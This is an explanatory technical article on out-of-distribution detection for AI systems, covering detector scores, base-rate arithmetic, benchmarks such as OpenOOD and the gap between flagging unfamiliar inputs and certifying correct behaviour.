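# Limits of out-of-distribution detection for verifying normal behaviour of AI systems

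## What does it mean to flag an anomaly, and what would it take to certify normal behaviour?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for recognising inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine-learning system. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples, so no programmer writes out the rules it follows. Developers then measure its errors on further examples from the same source. Those measurements may be a poor guide to its errors on other kinds of input, but the system will usually still produce an output. An OOD detector runs inside or alongside the system and flags inputs that appear to differ from the training data.

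In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017 and relate it to four neighbouring problems: anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open set recognition (rejecting objects that belong to none of the classes a system has learned). They note that the boundaries between these fields often confuse readers. Those boundaries matter less when deciding what an engineer can justifiably conclude from an alarm or the lack of one.

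### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A car's vision system might be trained on footage of daytime roads. Its training distribution is the source of that footage, meaning the roads, weather, traffic and light in the proportions in which the cameras recorded them. Driving at night takes the system outside that distribution, an example given in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025). A pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian, but brightness and contrast have changed, so the error rates that the developers measured by day no longer apply. This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. In a semantic shift, the categories themselves change, for instance when a new type of vehicle appears on the road.

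The detector gives each camera frame a numerical score, and here a higher score means a less familiar frame. The developers pick a threshold, and any frame that scores above it sets off an alarm. An ordinary daytime frame, perhaps with low sun on wet asphalt, may score above the threshold, which is a false alarm. A night frame under bright street lamps may stay below it, which is a miss. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of abnormal cases that do not.

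Moving a detector's threshold trades missed anomalies against false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), a study of software that detects computer break-ins, describes the two extremes. A detector that flags everything catches every break-in but has a false alarm rate of 100%. At the other extreme, the detector flags nothing, so it raises no false alarms but misses every break-in. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves between these extremes.

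Researchers most often report the area under that curve, called AUROC. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes it as the probability that an anomalous example gets a higher OOD score than an in-distribution one. With an AUROC of 0.95, a randomly chosen night frame will score higher than a randomly chosen day frame 95% of the time. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the error rates at the one threshold a car will use.

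Papers often report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but which error it measures depends on which inputs count as positives. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, counts familiar inputs as positives. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and its false positives are anomalies that the detector also accepts, so its FPR95 is a miss rate. *Outlier Exposure* instead counts anomalies as positives, so its threshold catches 95% of anomalies and its FPR95 is a false alarm rate.

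### Flags, bounds and guarantees

Write $x$ for an input, $s(x)$ for its score, $\tau$ for the threshold and $f$ for the system under watch. Let "fail" mean that the system violates its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. People who speak of verifying an AI system may have any of these claims in mind:

- A flag: the score of this input passed the threshold, $s(x) > \tau$.
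- A bound: if inputs come from a stated distribution $D$, the system fails with probability at most $p$, or $\Pr_{x \sim D}[f \text{ fails on } x] \le p$.
- A guarantee: no input in a stated set $S$ makes the system fail, or $f$ meets its specification for all $x \in S$.

Certifying normal behaviour means establishing a bound or a guarantee. For the car, a bound might be that the system overlooks a pedestrian in at most one frame in a million in daytime traffic in this city. A guarantee might be that no brightness change of up to 10% in any of these 5,000 images makes the system overlook the pedestrian. The bound permits failures, even if they are concentrated in one group. A system that overlooks every child in a yellow raincoat can satisfy it if such children are rare enough in $D$. The guarantee permits no failures within $S$ but does not cover anything outside it. Engineers try to establish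 bounds through long failure-free trials and guarantees through mathematical proof, and each method has its own conditions.

A detector by itself supplies only flags. The notation makes the reason visible: the flag contains neither the specification nor the behaviour of $f$. It compares an input with past inputs. One could swap the vision system for a much worse one trained on the same footage, and a detector that looks only at the camera frames would give exactly the same scores. (Some detectors read the system's internal states or its outputs, and their scores would change, but even these scores measure unfamiliarity or uncertainty. They do not check the output against a requirement.)

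Part of the confusion is that "normal" can mean either usual or as it should be. Intrusion detection has long kept these meanings apart. Axelsson distinguishes anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a user or computer as suspect, from policy detection, where somebody decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable. The distinction is more easily lost in the newer literature. Hodge and colleagues found authors who treat an OOD detector's accuracy as a measure of how safely the system will operate, and who thereby "conflate safe/unsafe with ID/OoD" (ID stands for in-distribution). Hodge and colleagues argue that even a detector that is right 99% of the time does not make a system safe, since the remaining 1% can be enough for serious hazards. An unknown situation is also not necessarily unsafe, because the system may handle it perfectly well.

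Their traffic-sign example shows how the two notions differ. Suppose a firm builds a sign reader for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the firm designed it for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training set may contain too few images of it. There may also be a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn, because the developers tuned it for the best overall score. A detector that measures resemblance to the training data is likely to flag the Chinese sign but unlikely to flag this last one, even though the model will misread it.

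### Ten dangerous cases in a million

If a detector catches 95% of dangerous cases, a case that sets off no alarm is very probably safe, but the detector contributes less to that probability than one might think. A good error rate may therefore not be enough to certify a case as safe when no alarm sounds.

Suppose that a system handles a million cases, of which ten are dangerous, and that the detector has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 5% each. Of the 999,990 safe cases it flags 5%, or about 50,000. Of the ten dangerous cases it catches 9.5 on average and misses 0.5. So some 50,010 alarms contain 9.5 real dangers, and an alarm is genuine about once in 5,300 times. About 949,990 cases pass in silence, and 0.5 of them are dangerous, which makes the probability that a silent case is dangerous

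$$\frac{0.5}{949{,}991} \approx 5 \text{ in } 10 \text{ million}.$$

The large number of false alarms is the better-known half of this result. Axelsson considered a small computer installation with a million log entries a day, twenty of which came from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond. In the example above, about half of the alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put the false alarm rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

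Benchmarks hide how often alarms would be false when anomalies are rare, because they make anomalies common. *Outlier Exposure* used one anomaly for every five ordinary examples in its tests. At that ratio, if a detector missed 5% of anomalies and flagged 5% of ordinary examples, 79% of its alarms would be correct. If only ten in a million examples were dangerous, the same detector would have the same AUROC, but only 0.02% of its alarms would be correct.

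Certification depends on the cases where the detector raises no alarm. Without the detector, a random case has a 100 in 10 million probability of being dangerous. If the detector raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 5 in 10 million, an improvement by a factor of 19. But we can be almost certain that such a case is safe mostly because dangerous cases were rare to begin with. Axelsson makes the general point that the probability of no intrusion, given no alarm, stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate. Even a detector that catches nothing would therefore seem to have an excellent record.

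The factor of 19 is therefore what the detector contributes, and it stands or falls with the 5% miss rate. Testers obtain that rate by running the detector on cases that they already know to be abnormal, which means cases that they collected, staged or thought of. The calculation quietly assumes that the rate carries over to the dangers that will actually occur. If it does not, the numbers change as follows, with the false alarm rate still at 5%:

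| Miss rate on the dangers that occur | Dangerous cases missed, out of ten | Probability that a silent case is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | about 5 in 10 million |
| 50% | 5 | about 53 in 10 million |
| 100% | 10 | about 105 in 10 million |

In the last row, a case that raises no alarm is slightly more likely to be unsafe than if there were no detector, because false alarms have removed some safe cases from the unflagged group. An operator would have trouble telling which row applies, because every row has roughly 50,000 alarms, nearly all false, and the missed cases go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

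There are good reasons to doubt that the tested rate will hold outside the test. Hodge and colleagues report that measured performance depends heavily on which OOD samples the evaluators chose, and that detectors can do well on kinds of anomaly they have been exposed to and poorly on new ones. The arithmetic also equates unfamiliar inputs with dangerous ones. Testers usually measure how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses, which leaves out dangers that look familiar, like the sign that the model never learned.

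### The closed-world assumption

Inferring that a system is safe because nothing was flagged relies on what logic and database design call the closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded as true is false. For example, if a railway timetable lists no train at 3:10, we conclude that there isn't one. This inference is sound as long as the timetable is complete.

In machine learning, Hodge and colleagues use the term for the assumption that training, test and operating data all come from one distribution. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, add the assumptions that the environment stays the same and that nobody changes the model after deployment. In safety engineering, the list of hazards has to be complete. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the traditional argument, in which engineers design a system to a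 precise specification, identify its hazards systematically, and then show that it behaves as specified and that they have analysed every hazard. *Safe AI* (2022) lists further supports, including a well-defined operating context and a responsible human who can take over.

For a signalling relay or an engine controller this is often a reasonable approximation. Road traffic, however, is what the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) calls an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces how the industry's standards deal with this. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, concentrates on harm from malfunctions and so implicitly assumes that a car is safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. ISO 21448 also covers possible gaps in the requirements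 themselves and has developers keep searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, but it still assumes that they will have found enough of them by the time of release.

That presumption fails if hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that there are very many kinds and each is very rare. If there were 100,000 kinds of hazard and each turned up once in a billion miles, a car would meet a hazard about every 10,000 miles. A test fleet that drove 100 million miles would meet fewer than a tenth of the kinds. Even if its engineers fixed every one it met, the car would run into hazards almost as often as before. These figures are invented, but Koopman and Widen worry about this kind of distribution. To address the problem, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires manufacturers to keep measuring safety after deployment and to correct what they find.

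The usual remedy is to define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, and to claim safety only there. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that many deployed systems are reliable only within such a domain. This approach is sensible, but somebody has to notice when the system leaves its ODD. A human pilot can refuse to fly into a storm. Without a human operator, the system has to recognise the limits of its ODD itself, and engineers want OOD detectors for this purpose.

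False alarms can cause harm. A robotaxi may stop in place when its software is uncertain, and Koopman and Widen point out that a vehicle that stops to avoid a crash can block an ambulance or a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its operations. A detector with a very low threshold for flagging anomalies would cause more of these stops.

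Misses are harder to deal with, because a learned system can fail to register the feature that makes a situation new. Koopman and Widen give the example of a system whose training data contain too few people in yellow clothing. It might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. A detector that relies on the same learned features may well have the same blind spot and raise no alarm.

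## How do out-of-distribution detectors work, and how well do they score?

Most OOD detectors leave the trained system unchanged and compute a score from numbers it already produces. In an image classifier, these can be features or logits. The features are the several hundred or several thousand numbers in the last hidden layer, which summarise the image. From the features, the network computes one logit for each class, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. Some detectors use the logits and others measure distances between features, while a few need a second model or extra training. In all the formulas below, a higher score $s(x)$ means a less familiar input.

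### Softmax probability and energy

The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest detector takes the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and flags inputs for which it is low, so $s(x) = -\max_i p_i(x)$. The idea is that a network with classes for cars, trucks and pedestrians should give none of them a high probability when the picture shows a cow, but networks often do. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which classified it with an average confidence of 91%. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.90 on this noise, because real digits usually got an even higher probability. So the MSP can be badly wrong as a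 measure of confidence and still be useful for ranking inputs.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits: if every logit rises by ten, the probabilities stay exactly the same. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this level, the energy:

$$s(x) = E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly that logit with its sign reversed. Low energy means that at least one class responded strongly. Here are four images with invented logits:

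| Image | Logits (car, truck, pedestrian) | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 10, 4, 2 | 0.997 | −10.0 |
| Pickup, halfway between car and truck | 9, 9, 1 | 0.500 | −9.7 |
| Cow | 6, 0, −2 | 0.997 | −6.0 |
| Snow on the lens | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.506 | −2.7 |

For the car, the three exponentials are about 22,026, 55 and 7. Their sum is 22,088, so the probability is 22,026/22,088 = 0.997 and the energy is −log 22,088 = −10.0. Each of the cow's logits is exactly 4 lower than the car's, so its probabilities are the same and its energy is 4 higher. An MSP detector that flags anything below 0.9 accepts the cow and flags the pickup, a familiar vehicle that is hard to classify. An energy detector with its threshold at −8 flags the cow and the snow and accepts the pickup.

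These logits favour the energy score, but Liu and colleagues report a similar result for two real images. Their network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. It gave one of those photographs a softmax probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six other datasets, using energy instead of softmax probability cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets.

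Liu and colleagues argue that familiar images have low energy because training pushes down the energy of the training examples. The usual training loss cannot guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not those probabilities. In practice, networks tend to give familiar images larger logits, though not always.

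### Distances between features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved from the logits to the features. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$. For each class $c$ they compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features, and for all classes together a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

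$$s(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by its usual spread, so a deviation of 5 adds much more to the distance in a feature that typically varies by 1 than in one that typically varies by 10. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with this shared covariance, the distance measures how improbable the input is under the class that fits it best.

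Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by pointing out that Gaussian features would lead exactly to a softmax classifier. The converse need not hold, so a softmax classifier's success does not show that its features are Gaussian. In their test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the anomalies, MSP missed 68% of the anomalies at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the plain Mahalanobis score missed 45%. The Mahalanobis miss rate fell to 4% when they also changed each image's pixels slightly before scoring it and combined distances from several layers. They chose the layer weights on validation samples, though they report that the method keeps its performance when tuned on training data alone.

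Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on such features and found that they were not normally distributed. Their own detector makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It scales each feature list to length 1, $z(x) = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, stores the result for every training image, and scores a new image by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the store:

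$$s(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k = 50$, the setting used for CIFAR-10, one unusual training image nearby is not enough to make a new image look familiar. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 29% of anomalies on average, compared with 38% for both energy and Mahalanobis distance and 58% for MSP. The miss rate for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 6% on one foreign dataset to 84% on another. A different training method, which packs the features of each class more tightly, lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's average miss rate to 11%. Even with this training, it missed 39% of the images from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10.

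Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) combine the two distances in *COMBOOD*. They compute the nearest-neighbour distance on the last hidden layer and a Mahalanobis distance on the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer, then convert both into confidence scores and add them. They use all the activation layers because a network loses information about the image at each step, and a distance computed at the last layer cannot recover it.

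### Density under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves and can assign a probability density $p(x)$ to any image. This seems to allow the most direct detector, which gives each image the score $s(x) = -\log p(x)$ and flags those with low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a model that computes the density exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and images of house numbers averaged 2.39, so Glow assigned a much higher density to the house numbers, even though its training data contained none. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Glow trained on pictures of clothing also assigned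 a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing (1.83 bits against 2.96), and two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. A detector built on these densities would mostly flag images of the kind the model was trained on instead of the unfamiliar ones.

Glow converts an image into a code and calculates the image's density by multiplying the code's density by a volume factor, which measures how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume factor explained why the house numbers had higher densities than the CIFAR-10 images. The codes of the house numbers had slightly lower densities, as one would hope, but the volume factor outweighed this difference. However, when the team trained a version of Glow with the same volume factor for every image, the house numbers still had higher densities.

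Their remaining explanation is that the gap depends on the means and variances of the two datasets and on the curvature of the model's density. House-number pictures have pixel values with a similar mean to those of CIFAR-10 but less variation. A Gaussian distribution over 3,072 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shows how less variation can raise the density. The density is highest where all the numbers are 0, but random draws almost never land near that point. A typical draw has a squared distance of about 3,072 from it, which puts its log density about 1,536 below the peak. Foreign data with the same mean and half the standard deviation have a squared distance of about 768, which puts their log density only about 384 below the peak. Their density is therefore about $e^{1152}$ times higher, although the distribution would practically never produce anything like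 them.

This account also fits the asymmetry that Nalisnick and colleagues observed, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. It suggests that density is the wrong quantity to threshold in high dimensions, even if the model has learned the distribution perfectly. A detector could instead test whether an input's density is typical, and flag unusually high values as well as unusually low ones. It could also divide the density by the density under a cruder background model, to cancel out whatever makes an image easy to predict in general.

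### Training on example outliers

All the detectors so far learn only from familiar data. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* adds a large collection of unrelated examples and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; p(x'))\right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on training examples $x$ with label $y$. The second compares the classifier's probabilities for an outlier $x'$ with the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and is smallest when every class gets the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. After this training, the ordinary MSP score works better.

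Using millions of small web images as the outliers for CIFAR-10 cut the false alarm rate from 35% to 9.5%, with 5% of anomalies missed, and raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98. The test anomalies came from different datasets than the training outliers, so the classifier had learned more than a list of specific anomalies. A classifier of house numbers learned to flag emojis after training with natural photographs as the outliers. The choice of outliers matters a great deal. A classifier trained with noise-distorted images as the outliers memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. Liu and colleagues combined the method with their energy score, which cut the average miss rate for CIFAR-10 from 8.5% to 3.3% at 5% false alarms.

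*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that the method helps less when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle. For example, training on random photographs did little to help a detector find faults in manufactured parts. This is unsurprising, since a scratched screw looks much more like a good screw than like a random photograph. A detector in a road vehicle faces both difficulties, because normal street scenes vary enormously and a dangerous difference may occupy only a few pixels.

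### Recording the range of each neuron

Engineers can also check a trained network with little computation by monitoring its neurons directly. The monitor records each neuron's values, called activations, during training and raises an alarm if they leave their usual range in operation. Some monitors store the intervals in which the recorded values fell. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues, 2022) used the mean plus or minus about two standard deviations, which should cover 95% of a neuron's values if they follow a Gaussian distribution.

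A monitor that raised an alarm whenever any neuron left its range would give too many false alarms. With 100 independent neurons, each in range 95% of the time, all would be in range for only 0.6% of ordinary images. Hashemi and colleagues therefore compute the share of neurons that are out of range and compare it with the shares for 100 calibration images, a method called conformal anomaly detection. The monitor raises an alarm if hardly any calibration image had as large a share, with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of about 5%.

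They tried this on a network that finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes. The results for one monitored layer, with 100 images in each row, were:

| Images | Flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| New images from the training dataset | 3 |
| Same source, slight random noise (variance 0.02) | 7 |
| Same source, more noise (variance 0.04) | 91 |
| Same source, small deliberate pixel changes meant to mislead the network | 65 |
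| Two other street-scene datasets | 100 each |

The monitor hardly reacted to the slight noise, although the network was already finding far fewer objects. Hashemi and colleagues consider this less critical because the network still found the large ones, but a distant pedestrian is not a large object. The monitor did flag every image from KITTI, a dataset also recorded from a car in a German city. The streets are unlikely to have been new to the network, so the monitor may have responded to a different camera or different image processing. The monitor also checks neurons one by one, so it does not flag an image if every neuron has an ordinary value, even when those values have never occurred together.

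### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test a detector by treating one dataset as familiar and others as foreign. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardised these tests, whose results had become hard to compare across papers. Its largest suite uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 45,000 held-out photographs as the familiar test images. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (nature photographs), Textures and OpenImage-O.

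For the smaller CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the out-of-distribution datasets by content, counting photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its out-of-distribution datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Some of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore follows from the definition, because "near" partly means "hard to detect".

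Zhang and colleagues also fixed flaws in the OpenOOD benchmark. In the first version, the example outliers available for training shared categories with the test anomalies, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps them apart and sets aside separate out-of-distribution images for tuning. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods, and none performed best on every dataset. They also added a stricter test, in which blurred or otherwise altered pictures of familiar classes count as familiar, so a detector should not flag a blurry picture of a dog. All current detectors performed significantly worse on this test.

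The table below gives averages over the near and far sets of the ImageNet suite. The figures for ResNet-50, an older network, come from *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), and those for the more modern ConvNeXt-B come from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026). Zhang and colleagues count anomalies as positives, so FPR95 in their suite is the false alarm rate at the threshold where a detector misses 5% of anomalies. Papers that use the suite presumably do the same. The first version of OpenOOD used the opposite convention, which makes FPR95 the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate.

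| Detector | Network | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR95 | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 66% | 0.85 | 51% |
| Energy | ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 69% | 0.89 | 38% |
| Mahalanobis | ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 85% | 0.74 | 63% |
| ReAct | ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 67% | 0.94 | 26% |
| MSP | ConvNeXt-B | 0.81 | 68% | 0.90 | 42% |
| Energy | ConvNeXt-B | 0.82 | 62% | 0.92 | 29% |
| GEN | ConvNeXt-B | 0.85 | 59% | 0.94 | 25% |

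ReAct caps unusually large feature values before it computes an energy score. GEN, like MSP, uses only the classifier's output. On ResNet-50, ReAct halves MSP's far-OOD error but leaves the near-OOD error unchanged. The Mahalanobis score, which did well on house numbers in 2018, is barely better than chance on near OOD and slightly worse than chance on SSB-hard. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the same far-OOD figures for the older detectors to two decimal places, so the two papers evidently share one set of runs and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

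Other detectors from 2026 show the same split between near and far OOD data. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 56% on the near sets and 28% on the far sets with the Swin-T network. On that network, ASH, which prunes the features before computing an energy-style score, has an AUROC of about 0.46 on near OOD and 0.45 on far OOD, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An engineer cannot assume that a detector that scored well on other networks will score well on a new one.

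Some newer detectors use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of "negative" words for other things, and they flag it when too much of the similarity is to the negative words. *TINS* (2026), which learns negative descriptions during testing, reaches an AUROC of 0.81 and an FPR95 of 62% on SSB-hard, and 0.84 and 54% on NINCO. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its FPR95 is 33% for near OOD and 2.9% for far OOD, compared with 63% and 20% for the method used for comparison.

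A high average AUROC can depend on how the test sets are grouped. Rajasekaran and colleagues report average ImageNet AUROCs of 0.98 on far OOD and 0.81 on near OOD, but no error rates at any threshold. They use an older grouping in which Textures and handwritten digits are the far sets and iNaturalist and OpenImage-O count as near, whereas version 1.5 counts the latter two as far. Their far average therefore depends on telling photographs from handwritten digits, for which their detector scores 0.999.

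### Foreign images from inside the dataset

When foreign images come from a different dataset, a detector can exploit differences in how people collected and processed the images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, removed this clue by looking for foreign images within ImageNet itself. They started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and annotators examined each one using image searches and model-written descriptions. One image labelled "electric ray", for example, showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that is not one of the classes. The resulting test set has 655 images.

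Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best pairing of detector and classifier missed 64% of the out-of-distribution images. It used a Mahalanobis variant on DINOv3, a very large network that learned from unlabelled images. On ResNet-50, the best detector missed 80%. Across all the methods they tried, including those based on image-caption networks, the miss rate was never below 51%.

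These images are unusually hard because each had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet. They represent confusable objects fairly well, but not the full range of things that might go wrong. Detectors have improved on less extreme tests. For another large network, the best miss rate on the new set was 3.8 times that on NINCO, which implies that the network missed only about a fifth of NINCO or somewhat less. The new set is also hard partly because it is difficult to define which images fall outside the 1,000 classes. Of the 2,597 candidates, 962 turned out to show one of those classes, and the annotators could not settle on any label for another 980.

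If the ten dangerous cases in the earlier example were as hard to detect as these 655 images, the absence of an alarm would make danger only 1.5 times less likely, instead of 19 times.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, so it is itself a generative model and comes with a score. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to a text, adjusted for the text's length of $n$ tokens, so a less likely text has a higher perplexity:

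$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. A garbled string has a high perplexity, so it is easy to flag. But perplexity, like image densities, makes anything easy to predict look familiar. A message that repeats one phrase fifty times is strange, yet after the first few repetitions the model predicts the rest almost perfectly. Perplexity is also low for a harmful request in fluent English and high for a harmless list of rare surnames.

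Distance scores need little change to work on text. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance from a new text's numbers to those of a set of reference texts. Hidden-state scores do the same with the language model's own internal activations, which range monitors can also check.

Language models pose a new difficulty because they have a separate list of activations for every token, and the detector's designer has to decide how to combine them. Averaging over a 1,000-token prompt gives a strange ten-token passage only 1% of the weight. Using the score of the most unusual token instead would catch the passage, but then any one of the 1,000 tokens could raise a false alarm. If each token had a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the tokens were independent, 63% of ordinary prompts would be flagged.

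Early experiments with small text classifiers already showed that detection is harder when the new data resembles the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, then used MSP to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. *Outlier Exposure* also improved detection on text. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, training on Wikipedia sentences as outliers cut the false alarm rate from 42% to 5% at a miss rate of 10%. These classifiers were tiny by today's standards and had learned only the topics in their training sets, so the figures are a weak guide to how such scores would perform on a modern language model.

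It is unclear what should count as out-of-distribution (OOD) for a language model trained on much of the web. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD when it places its probability where the reference distribution has practically none. For an image classifier, the list of classes determines in practice what is OOD, so a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. A language model has no such list, and its training text touches on almost every subject, often in collections that outsiders cannot inspect. Training also happens in stages, so a topic may be common in the web text but absent from the much smaller set of conversations later used to train the model to respond. It is not obvious which of the two should be the reference.

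Large vision networks have the same problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues call the Denison barb, a fish, out-of-distribution, meaning that it belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. But DINOv3 learned from well over a billion images, which may well include Denison barbs, perhaps many of them.

A workable alternative is to choose a narrower reference. Designers of task-oriented dialogue systems have long done this to detect what they call "out-of-domain" requests. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) compares several scores, including MSP, and sets the threshold that works best on a validation set. A bank could collect the requests its assistant is meant to handle and flag any new request that is far from them. The detector would flag a request for a sonnet, even though the underlying model was trained on thousands of sonnets and could easily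 write one. It would pass a request about a loan whether or not the model calculates the interest correctly.

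## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

As with the bank's loan requests, the output can be right or wrong whether or not the input is familiar. The table below shows the four possible combinations, using photographs from CIFAR-10 and the labels a trained network gave them. The examples come from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), and the unfamiliar images are ordinary ones with the brightness turned up.

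| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary cat; the network's label is "cat" | An ordinary frog; the network's label is "ship" |
| Unfamiliar input | The same cat, much too bright; the label is still "cat" | A dog, much too bright; the label is "plane" |

An OOD detector tries to separate the top row from the bottom row, whereas a safety claim requires the right-hand column to be empty or nearly empty. A perfect OOD detector would flag the bright cat, which the network got right, and pass the frog, which it got wrong. Hodge and colleagues' example of a traffic sign that the model failed to learn belongs in the same cell as the frog.

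Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by the columns. Write $\Omega(x)$ for the right answer to input $x$. The scope of a system $f$ is the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Out-of-model-scope detection is the task of rejecting every input outside the set that the network handles correctly. If engineers replace the network with a better one, this set grows and the ideal monitor for this task changes with it, while the ideal OOD detector stays the same.

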